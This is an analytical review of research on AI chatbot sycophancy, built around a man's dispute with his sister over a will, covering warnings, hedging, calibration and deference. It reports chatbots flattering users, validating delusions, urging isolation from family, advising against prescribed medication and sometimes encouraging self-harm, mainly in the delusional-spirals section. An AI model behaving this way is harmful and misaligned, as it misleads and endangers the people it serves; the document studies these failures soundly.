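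The answer matters for the man because, if he was already sure of his sister's guilt when he came to the chatbot, the main harm of its agreement may be that nobody questioned him. A warning about the chatbot's character would not fix that. A later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), partly addresses this question by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with one that presents several perspectives without taking a side and, in two of its studies, also with one that challenges the user.

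### What else could explain the effect

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that agreement may work by making people feel understood. They asked participants how much the chatbot made them feel understood, validated, accepted and cared for, and no warning significantly changed the answers. Someone who has been warned that a chatbot may flatter them can still feel that it listened. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people preferred the sycophantic chatbot because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

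But what makes people like a chatbot may differ from what changes their minds. The warnings also left the chatbot's words and arguments unchanged, so those could be the cause rather than the feeling of being understood, which also stayed stable. Study 2a is some evidence against feeling understood as the cause, since a warm and personal style should make people feel more understood, yet it didn't make agreement more influential. However, people may feel understood by any reply that says they were right, whatever its tone.

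A simpler possibility is that the supportive replies leave out the other person. Cheng and colleagues found that supportive replies mentioned the other person and their point of view significantly less often than critical replies did. Ibrahim and colleagues also instructed their chatbot not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it, so it would not have brought up an apology on its own. A participant who completely distrusted this chatbot could still finish the conversation without considering the other person's point of view.

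This explanation fits most of the results. Changing the tone, the supposed author or the banner does not restore the missing perspective, and none of those changes had much effect. It can also explain why warnings help people resist political persuasion. When a chatbot argues against someone's view, that person already knows some arguments for it. The man knows few arguments for his sister's innocence, so he has little to set against the chatbot's version even if he doubts it.

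Other experiments support it too, including those described by PsyPost, in which one-sided facts did more than validation to make people extreme. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, people who changed their minds mostly said they were persuaded by facts, evidence and logic tailored to them, and few mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise.

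Such comments have the same weakness as ratings of objectivity, because people may praise the facts when they were persuaded and complain about the source when they weren't. In the same study, unpersuaded participants complained that the AI lacked objectivity, and people's trust in AI somewhat affected how much they changed their minds. Landes and colleagues' finding that a bare recommendation works as well as one with good reasons is harder to reconcile with this explanation. But leaving out the other person's side may matter even when adding reasons for one's own side doesn't.

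People may also believe that they deserved the agreement. If you are sure you are right, a warning that a chatbot may agree with you when you are wrong gives you little reason to doubt its agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues connect this to the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The man might accept that chatbots flatter their users and still think this one was right about his sister. Sun and Wang's participant who attributed the chatbot's constant agreement to his own good points reasoned the same way.

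Not everyone reasoned like this. Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how objective the responses were "in this conversation", and the warning lowered those ratings slightly, so at least some participants applied it to themselves. Flattery may also work on people who recognise it as insincere, as it did in a 2010 paper by Chan and Sengupta that Ibrahim and colleagues cite.

A warning attached to a particular sentence is harder to dismiss as meant for other people. When Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an early version of their interface, participants paid most attention to tags directly beneath the chatbot's messages and rarely used a panel that stayed open beside the chat. In the man's case, the interface could tag the sentence in which the chatbot accepted his account of his sister's motives, with a note that the chatbot had no other account.

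## When does agreeable advice harm people, and when does it help?

A chatbot that takes its users' side can still pull them away from their first opinion. The best evidence comes from the main experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann ran in March 2026. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30. Some decisions had a right answer, such as working out a tax bill, while others depended on taste or conscience, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

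Participants read each problem and said which way they were leaning. In about a third of cases, they then decided on their own. In another third, they first talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes. In the rest, they talked to a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned opposite ways ended up closer together after talking to it, when taking its advice at face value should have moved them further apart. Among people who decided alone, the average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

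The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, but only ten passed even the loose threshold of p < .10. One task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, passed it in the opposite direction. Moral decisions did not differ significantly from the rest.

The chatbot told to encourage people was much more one-sided, with 77 per cent of its considerations favouring the user. It left the two camps about as far apart as people who had decided alone. The interval for this difference runs from 0.10 standard deviations closer together to 0.04 further apart, which rules out all but a very small push to extremes. The extra sycophancy did influence people, because it cancelled the ordinary chatbot's effect of bringing the camps closer together.

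Few researchers expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 of them, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked them to assume that the chatbot was sycophantic. Eighty-two per cent predicted that it would move people's views further apart, and only 10 per cent predicted convergence at least as large as the experiment found. The questionnaire mentioned sycophancy first, which may have made the experts more pessimistic.

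Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that about three quarters were less sycophantic than their ordinary chatbot, with no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. Participants did not want more flattery, and rated the encouraging chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, though the differences were under a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

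### How slanted advice can still inform

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect flattery from a chatbot and discount it. Suppose two people estimate the same tax bill, one at $8,000 and the other at $12,000. The chatbot calculates $10,000 but shades its answer by $500 towards each person's estimate, so it tells the first $9,500 and the second $10,500. If both know about the shading, they can undo it and arrive at $10,000, so only shading they don't expect can mislead them.

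The example also shows that people can converge without discounting what the chatbot says. Even if both people believe it completely, the gap between them falls from $4,000 to $1,000, because the chatbot has information they don't. Participants' errors on tasks with a right answer did shrink by 0.12 standard deviations after they talked to the ordinary chatbot.

The case for discounting is stronger on questions of preference, where the chatbot mostly listed considerations. If weighted equally, these considerations favored the user's own side, and Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people gave extra weight to the opposing ones. They also found more convergence among people who used AI at least weekly, who have had more chances to learn how it flatters. But frequent users may differ in other ways, such as asking better questions, and the experiment didn't measure how much flattery anyone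 expected.

If people do discount flattery they expect, that could be another reason warning labels changed so little. Such people would already assume that a chatbot may agree too readily, so a label with that warning would give them no new information.

### What the thirty tasks leave out

In these tasks the chatbot could help by doing the arithmetic, explaining a lottery or mentioning a cost the participant had missed, and the opening message described the problem fairly. In the will dispute it has no calculation of its own to bias, so it in effect starts from the man's figure and adds the $500. If he discounts the flattery perfectly, he ends where he began. Otherwise, he moves further in the direction he already leaned.

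The tasks also involved no quarrels, since the other people in them were anonymous strangers who stood to gain or lose a few dollars. Participants had formed their leanings moments earlier and had little reason to defend them. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake, and mention politics and conflict between groups as possible cases.

### Opinions people already hold

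*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, participants discussed gun control with either the ordinary GPT-4o, a version instructed to validate their views, or a version instructed to challenge them. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about dogs and cats.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.7 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.0 points higher, while the challenging one made attitudes 2.3 points less extreme. The ordinary version did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. So these experiments show that a developer could build a chatbot that hardens political opinions, but they provide little evidence that ordinary ones were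 doing so.

Politics may be a mild test of ordinary chatbots, because developers have reason to make them careful about it. The third experiment is more useful for understanding how agreement works. Some chatbots gave facts for or against the user's view, while others only validated or disagreed. Among those that gave no facts, agreeing and disagreeing chatbots did not detectably differ in their effect on how extreme users' views were. If people had deferred to the chatbot as an authority on gun control, its agreement alone should have shifted their views at least a little.

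Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This supports the suspicion that agreement makes a chatbot seem objective. That possibility is the main problem with the evidence for version B of the multiplier hypothesis.

A newer experiment found even less effect on opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 Americans discuss content moderation, the four-day week and single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. The objective version put accuracy ahead of agreement, the soft-sycophantic one was gentle and supportive, and the hard-sycophantic one agreed even when that meant getting the facts wrong.

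In a test where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82 per cent of the time, the baseline version 60 per cent and the hard-sycophantic version 9 per cent. Yet people changed their opinion ratings in 36 to 39 per cent of discussions, whichever of the four versions they used.

Confidence differed a little more between versions. It fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version, 9.7 per cent with the hard-sycophantic version and 3.6 per cent with the baseline. The hard-sycophantic result is hard to explain if agreement protects people's confidence. With only about 50 people per version, some of this may be chance, and the overall test across all four versions was not quite significant (p = .056).

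People trusted the objective version less than the baseline (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5) and found it less respectful, even though it was much better at resisting pressure to give wrong answers.

### Compared with what?

These studies seem to disagree partly because they compare agreement with different alternatives. Suppose the man is 60 per cent sure that his sister pressured their mother, and would stay at 60 if he asked nobody. Suppose also that an agreeable chatbot would raise his confidence to 62 per cent, while a neutral one would lower it to 58 and a challenging one to 45. The effect of agreement is then 2 percentage points compared with no chatbot, 4 compared with a neutral one and 17 compared with a challenging one.

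All three figures are correct. He can use the first to see whether he would have been better off not asking. A developer can use the second to see what affirmation adds to an otherwise balanced reply. The third combines the effect of being agreed with and the effect of not hearing criticism, and most of it can come from the missing criticism.

| Study | Chatbot tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
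| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No chatbot | Opposite camps 0.22 standard deviations closer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to encourage | No chatbot | No significant difference |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | Chat about pets | Extremity up 2.7 points, certainty up 4.0 |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Chatbot told to put accuracy first | Confidence fell less often (3.6% against 13.9%) |
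| Cheng and colleagues | Told to support the user | Critical chatbot | People felt about a point more in the right, out of 7 |

Cheng and colleagues found the largest effect when they compared agreeable advice with criticism. Theirs is also the only study in the table about real personal conflicts, so the table alone can't show whether the topic or the comparison explains the larger effect.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, includes a footnote about a study of 1,099 people. Participants had one conversation about a conflict, either with a sycophantic chatbot or with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

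This suggests that much of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments came from the critical chatbot. It also counts against the idea that agreement does harm mainly by leaving out the other person's perspective, which the neutral chatbot was supposed to supply. But blaming the other person is not quite the same as believing you are right. People may also have taken the neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues' participants often did, in which case the study compared open agreement with replies that people read as quiet agreement.

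Nobody has yet compared the chatbot with the person the man would otherwise have asked, which is the comparison that matters most to him. A sycophantic chatbot may change little if he would have talked to a loyal friend, but if he would have called his aunt, he may lose the best evidence available.

### Three weeks of advice

In a longer trial reported in the same paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues recruited a sample of Americans that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Three groups each talked to a different version of GPT-4o (sycophantic, neutral or challenging) about personal matters in 12 sessions over three weeks. A fourth group only filled in surveys. The topics involved possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do real harm.

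Each week participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still preferred people, but by 0.37 points less in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). The difference appeared early and lasted throughout.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups another measure explains. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59 per cent of the shift, finding the conversations helpful for 48 per cent, and feeling good afterwards for 34 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the three overlap. Greater certainty did not explain the shift, and people in the sycophantic group were no more certain of their views than people in the neutral group.

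The mediation analysis is weaker evidence than the trial because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's style but not the feeling of being understood, and someone who likes a chatbot for any reason may rate it highly on everything. Still, if people had turned to the sycophantic chatbot because it seemed to know better, one would expect greater certainty to explain some of the effect.

The trial also avoids the timing problem in version B. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues checked whether people who already trusted AI advice responded more strongly, and found no significant difference on any main outcome. Those outcomes covered where people seek advice and how they see themselves and others, so prior trust could still affect how much a single reply changes someone's belief about a sister.

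How much harm the shift does is less clear. People in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people in the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), but they spent no less time with others. They did not become less humble about their opinions or more inclined to think themselves better than average. Some people may have gained a sympathetic listener with little harm to themselves.

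In a shorter experiment in the paper, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot were more likely than those with a neutral one to feel they had already talked the problem through (*d* = 0.26). They also expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort (*d* = 0.18). This points to a more specific risk, that the man could leave the conversation no surer of his sister's guilt and still decide not to ring his aunt.

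Many people would choose that chatbot. When 500 participants tried all three styles without labels, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people did not want more flattery, but their participants compared an already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. In this study, participants could compare the agreeable chatbot with one from which the researchers had removed the affirmation. People may like about as much agreement as chatbots now give them, which would explain both results.

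### Delusional spirals

A few people have suffered far more serious harm in real delusional spirals like those Chandra and colleagues simulated. The Human Line Project, a non-profit support group, had documented almost 300 such cases by February 2026. Chandra and colleagues also cite reports linking serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies.

In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The next month, 42 US state attorneys general demanded safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". *DelusionEval*, a test published in August 2026, reports five congressional hearings on chatbots and mental health. It also found that current chatbots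 still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey reports of harm, about half from users themselves and the rest mostly from relatives and partners. The researchers judged that delusions were present in 102 of them, and the most common theme was that the AI was conscious. Fifty of those 102 reports described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. In the other 52, the chatbot did something else or the report didn't say how it responded.

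Moore and colleagues obtained chat logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and used another model to label 391,562 messages. More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the study's definition, which includes restating what the user has said. In 37.5 per cent of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas. One chatbot described a user's thought as the sort of thing that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP".

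The chatbots were also unreliable in a crisis. They discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of replies to 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 per cent.

It is harder to say whether these users saw the chatbot as an authority. They all treated it as a person in some way and expressed affection for it, and one thanked it for being "the best mental lab partner", which sounds more like a collaborator than an authority. Moore and colleagues had no label for deference, so their figures can't show how common it was.

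*Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists the role the AI played in a table of cases from news and medical reports. One role, "oracle authority", applies to a 41-year-old man who developed delusions of persecution and grandeur after long use of AI at work, and to a person with no previous psychiatric incidents. The man had also had an earlier drug-induced psychosis, was taking hormone supplements and was hardly sleeping. In other cases, a chatbot encouraged someone to cut off the people helping him, or described a young man's parents as dangerous. Such advice isolates users from the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

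### How often users defer

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has looked for deference in ordinary conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They rated "authority projection", in which a user treats the AI as a superior or definitive guide. "You're the expert on this" counts as mild, "you know better than me" as moderate, and "I submit to your wisdom completely" as severe.

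Severe cases occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations and mild cases in roughly 1 in 175, according to Anthropic's summary. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 26,000 severe cases daily.

These figures are a poor measure of perceived authority. Many users in the more serious categories addressed Claude as a mentor, but others called it "Master", sometimes in role-play. The second-largest group consisted of conversations in which the user dominated the AI, which the classifier had flagged by mistake. The figures can also miss users who assume that Claude is well informed and fair, because they have no reason to say so. The man could treat a reply as strong evidence about his sister and still count as someone who uses the chatbot as a tool.

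Sharma and colleagues also looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, mostly because Claude validated what users already thought, and rarely because of outright fabrication. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, which is what the man wants to know about his sister. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried the most risk, and about 8 per cent of them had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion.

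In conversations with such potential, users who projected more authority onto Claude more often showed signs of having actually adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. Authority projection and emotional attachment had the strongest associations with these signs. Version B predicts this pattern, but the same model rated both authority projection and the signs from the same transcript. The timing problem also applies, since a user who has just followed Claude's advice may be more likely to write "you know better than me".

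Users' ratings are little help in finding the harm. People gave potentially distorting conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it tended to rate the conversation poorly, and some wrote "it wasn't me". But users who acted on a false belief kept rating their conversations favourably, presumably because they still believed it.

### What case reports cannot establish

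Case reports show that spirals happen and what they look like, but not how often they happen, because nobody knows how many people had similar conversations without coming to harm. Moore and colleagues found many of their participants through a support group and the press, so their cases are likely to be unusually severe. Most of the participants' chats were with GPT-4o, but this partly reflects when the researchers collected the logs and doesn't show how risky each model is.

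Some people would have developed delusions without a chatbot. A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 270,000 of a billion chatbot users would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would talk to a chatbot about what they were experiencing. The few hundred documented cases could therefore be coincidences, or a small part of a much larger problem.

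The transcripts don't settle cause either, since a chatbot that endorses a delusion may be strengthening it or just following along. Mehta and colleagues point out that existing evidence had not ruled out that users would have followed much the same course whatever the chatbot said. They add that contradicting a delusion, the obvious alternative, often doesn't work. The high rate of sycophancy in the logs doesn't establish cause without a comparison to the rate for people who talked to the same models just as much and stayed well.

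These cases are therefore weak evidence for the multiplier hypothesis, since they can't show that the same encouragement from a devoted friend would have done less damage. The chatbots' conduct was still unacceptable, because telling someone to stop taking prescribed medication is dangerous whether or not the chatbot started the delusion.

### What separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones

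The clearest difference between agreeable advice that helps and agreeable advice that harms is whether the chatbot adds anything the user didn't already have. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the chatbot flattered people but also gave them arithmetic and considerations they had overlooked. In a spiral, the chatbot only restates the user's own theory in grander language.

The effect of agreeable advice also depends on whether the chatbot still raises objections. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, convergence shrank from 0.22 standard deviations when 62 per cent of the considerations favoured the user to 0.03 when 77 per cent did. If that trend continued linearly, the chatbot would start pushing people apart at about 80 per cent. This is only a projection from one set of tasks, and the threshold for a family quarrel could be different. But it suggests that a mildly sycophantic chatbot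 can do some good only if it mentions what counts against the user.

The user's situation also matters. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as a bereavement or a mental health crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations. They also found more signs of actual harm when users were more vulnerable. Yet the three-week trial found no stronger effects among people with weaker social ties, so the smaller harms may not be limited to people who are obviously at risk.

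Finally, agreement is less dangerous when something outside the conversation can correct it before it has had much effect. Naveed and Fain had another 198 people write emails, including one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions of the chatbot. The emails improved by about 0.3 points out of 5 on average, and their final quality was much the same across versions. The man could safely ask an agreeable chatbot for help with an email asking the solicitor for the file on his mother's will, because the solicitor's reply will not depend on whether the chatbot agreed with him about his sister. If he asks for help with a letter accusing her, she may be the first person to disagree with it, after he has already sent it.

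## Does hedged wording make people rely on a chatbot less?

A chatbot that agrees with the man in the will dispute could hedge its agreement. Experiments show that hedges make people somewhat less likely to accept answers to factual questions. Whether hedging would protect him depends partly on the kind of hedge, because some are much more informative than others.

| Kind of hedge | What the chatbot might tell the man |
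|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "I'm an AI and can make mistakes." |
| Stated confidence | "I'm fairly sure your sister pressured your mother." |
| Condition | "If your account is complete, that sounds like pressure." |
| Named gap | "I don't know whether your mother saw the solicitor alone, and that matters a lot." |

A general disclaimer applies equally to every reply, so it gives users no reason to trust one reply less than another. The warning banners described earlier were similar, and they hardly changed how strongly people felt they were right. A stated level of confidence can be more informative, provided the chatbot is right more often when it states higher confidence.

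A condition leaves him to judge whether it holds. Suppose he would put the chance of pressure at 90 per cent if his account is complete, and at 40 per cent if it leaves out something important. His overall belief is then:

belief in pressure = chance the account is complete × 0.9 + chance it is incomplete × 0.4

If he is 95 per cent sure that his account is complete, he ends up 87.5 per cent sure of the pressure, so the condition barely lowers his confidence. If he thinks there is an even chance that he has missed something, he ends up 65 per cent sure. Naming a gap gives him a specific reason to doubt that his account is complete and helps him see whom to ask.

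### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 Americans eight yes/no medical questions that few lay people could answer from memory, and let them look up anything. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. For two of the groups, a random half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but").

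| | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the grammatical person matters, but the evidence for that is weak. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly on either measure in the table. Within each group, people agreed less with hedged answers than with unhedged ones, and the drop was larger for impersonal wording (from 84.7 to 70.9 per cent) than for first-person wording (from 79.5 to 73.4 per cent).

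Participants still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers, compared with 56 to 67 per cent of the unhedged wrong answers shown to the same groups.

The experiment provides little evidence for or against version C of the multiplier hypothesis, that lowering an AI's perceived authority lowers its influence. People rated the system about equally trustworthy with first-person hedges (3.86 out of 5) and without them (3.90), which suggests that they responded to the weaker claim rather than to a less authoritative source. But people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future, so their opinion of it may have changed in other ways.

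Participants also disagreed about why the AI hedged. Just over half of those who saw hedges thought it had failed to find or understand an answer, but a few thought it was avoiding liability. The man could easily read "I can't be certain" as an attempt to avoid liability rather than as doubt about his story.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured this in a simulated trivia game by introducing answers with different phrases. People relied on the answer 4 per cent of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 per cent after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96 per cent after "I am certain it's". The rate was also 68 per cent after the unhedged "I would answer it's", so "fairly sure" may not work as a hedge at all. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about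 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the user's next message after each one. Answers that expressed uncertainty tended to be followed by both requests for support and outright objections, with requests slightly favoured. Answers with disclaimers did not clearly favour either. Chatbots may hedge more on questions where people would query the answer anyway. A user who typed "Are you sure?" was also only asking the same chatbot again, and the logs don't record whether anyone consulted another source.

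### What calibration measures

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random. A hedge should be more useful if it appears mainly on wrong answers, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a test of this. When researchers attached hedges only to an AI's mistakes, people's acceptance of those mistakes fell from 59 to 34 per cent, while acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. When they placed hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct answers. Acceptance then fell by 16 points on the mistakes the AI flagged and by 18 points on correct answers, although neither change was statistically significant.

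A source is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should be correct. To measure how far a source falls short, researchers sort its answers into bins by confidence and calculate:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of [share of answers in the bin × size of the gap between average confidence and accuracy]

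Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence, and 45 of them (75 per cent) are right. It gives the other 40 with 60 per cent confidence, and 24 of them (60 per cent) are right. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the share of answers in each group, is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 percentage points.

A chatbot's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help people spot its wrong answers. If it is right half the time and always reports 50 per cent confidence, its calibration error is zero, but its right and wrong answers look equally reliable. To help people tell them apart, it also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Confidence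 scores assigned at random would score 50 per cent.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models with their readers on both measures. They recorded the probability that each of three models, all now old, internally assigned to its answers to exam and trivia questions. Participants saw only the model's written explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities scored about 75 to 78 per cent on discrimination, and the participants' estimates scored 59 to 60 per cent. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The internal probabilities contained useful information about the models' reliability that the written explanations didn't convey.

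In a second experiment, the explanations varied in stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and in length. Participants' confidence followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So if the chatbot tells the man that it can't be sure and then spends six paragraphs explaining how his sister's behaviour fits a pattern of pressure, the length may cancel the effect of the hedge.

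Steyvers and colleagues then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants in these cases were better at judging how likely the model was to be right and at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but they didn't answer more of the exam questions correctly. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. When participants in the exam experiments overruled a model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39 per cent. Similarly, knowing that the chatbot is unsure about his sister helps the man only if he can find out more from someone else.

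Even a well-calibrated model can be misunderstood if it expresses its confidence in words instead of numbers. According to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), models attach very different probabilities to words such as "likely" than people do. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence that models' stated confidence tends to be too high and partly imitates how people write in the training data.

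### What people make of a confidence label

A developer could instead show a confidence rating beside the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should I Trust This?* with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medication. Some screenshots included a high or low confidence rating, shown as a label, a percentage or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

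Participants rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to trust, which depended overwhelmingly on whether the chatbot had been right. The man will probably never get such a correction, so his first impression could last.

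The eight users Warren and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant thought high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check the answer herself. If the man read "85 per cent confident" that way, he might think the chatbot had verified what it said about his sister.

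Hedges may also make a chatbot less pleasant to use. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a word game run by Xu and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with plain advice from GPT than with advice that had added hedges or emphatic wording.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Calibration error depends on accuracy, which can be calculated only if the right answers are known, and family quarrels have no answer key. A developer could train a chatbot to predict how forum readers would vote, but "80 per cent" would then mean that four in five strangers who read the man's post would take his side, not that his sister was 80 per cent likely to be at fault.

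A developer can still detect some miscalibration without knowing what really happened, by comparing what the chatbot tells each side. Suppose that in many disputes like this one, it tells the brother there is an 80 per cent chance of pressure and tells the sister there is an 80 per cent chance that there was none. The two figures can't both be calibrated, because the first requires pressure in 80 per cent of the disputes and the second requires it in 20 per cent. Whatever the true rate, they are wrong by an average of at least 30 percentage points. But a chatbot that always gave both siblings a figure of 50 per cent would pass this test, whatever the facts of each dispute.

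The model's internal confidence doesn't help much either, because a model can be nearly certain that the events in his story amount to pressure even when it has no information about what the story leaves out.

Confidence levels therefore suit the factual parts of his problem, such as how long he has to contest the will. He can look up the answer, and a developer can measure how often the chatbot gets such questions right. Nobody can check a figure like "I'm 70 per cent sure your sister pressured your mother", so on that question the chatbot would do better to state what its verdict depends on and what evidence is missing. It could tell him, for example, that the solicitor's notes may record whether his mother was alone, and he could then request them.

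### Hedges and opinions

The experiments so far mostly used questions with known answers. Wu and colleagues also tested opinions, taken from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Each participant rated 24 statements, half factual and half opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, then read an AI's response and rated them again. The response was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), and gave either a little or a lot of supporting detail.

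Hedged responses moved people towards the AI's position by 10.6 points on average, about a third less than plain responses (15.6). Emphatic responses moved them 13.2 points. Responses with more citations, facts and statistics had more influence. People moved more on factual statements (15.4 points) than on opinions (10.9).

The AI agreed with the participant on about 63 per cent of the factual statements and 50 per cent of the opinions, or roughly 57 per cent overall. In 28.7 per cent of all cases, the AI agreed and the participant became surer, so people became surer about half the times that it agreed with them. Some of this may be noise, since no group rated the statements twice without seeing an AI response. In 19.3 per cent of cases, people moved away from the AI's position, most often after hedged responses.

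If hedging also reduced the effect of agreement by a third in the will dispute, a reply that would have raised the man's belief from 60 to 72 per cent would raise it only to about 68. He would then not send the accusing letter if he needs to be 70 per cent sure, but he would still send it if 65 is enough. However, Wu and colleagues' main analysis estimates the effect of tone across agreement and disagreement together, so hedging may mostly have stopped people from switching sides and done less to stop them from growing surer of what they already believed.

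The small study by Naveed and Fain came closer to testing hedged agreement on opinions. It found no clear difference between soft and hard sycophancy in how often people changed their opinions. But the soft version was instructed to acknowledge the user's view before gently raising any concerns, not to state what its agreement depended on.

### Hedged agreement in a quarrel

The closest study on personal conflicts is Yu and Rau's *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026). About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, followed by AI replies at five levels of support: critical, neutral, limited support, strong agreement and effusive agreement. Participants rated trust and competence highest for replies that were neutral or offered limited support, and lower for both criticism and strong agreement.

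Hedging could make the chatbot more persuasive to the man if a measured "yes" makes it seem more competent than an effusive one. Sun and Wang's participants similarly found agreement more authentic when it came without compliments. Yu and Rau didn't measure whether the replies changed anyone's beliefs about a conflict, so their study can't show whether hedging has this effect.

The table shows what each of the main experiments covered.

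| Study | Subject | Replies compared | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Medical facts | Hedged, plain | Agreement with the AI, accuracy |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Exam and trivia questions | Three levels of confidence, three lengths | Belief that the answer was right |
| Warren and colleagues | Gardening, mathematics, medication | High or low confidence, sources, no indicator | Perceived accuracy, trust |
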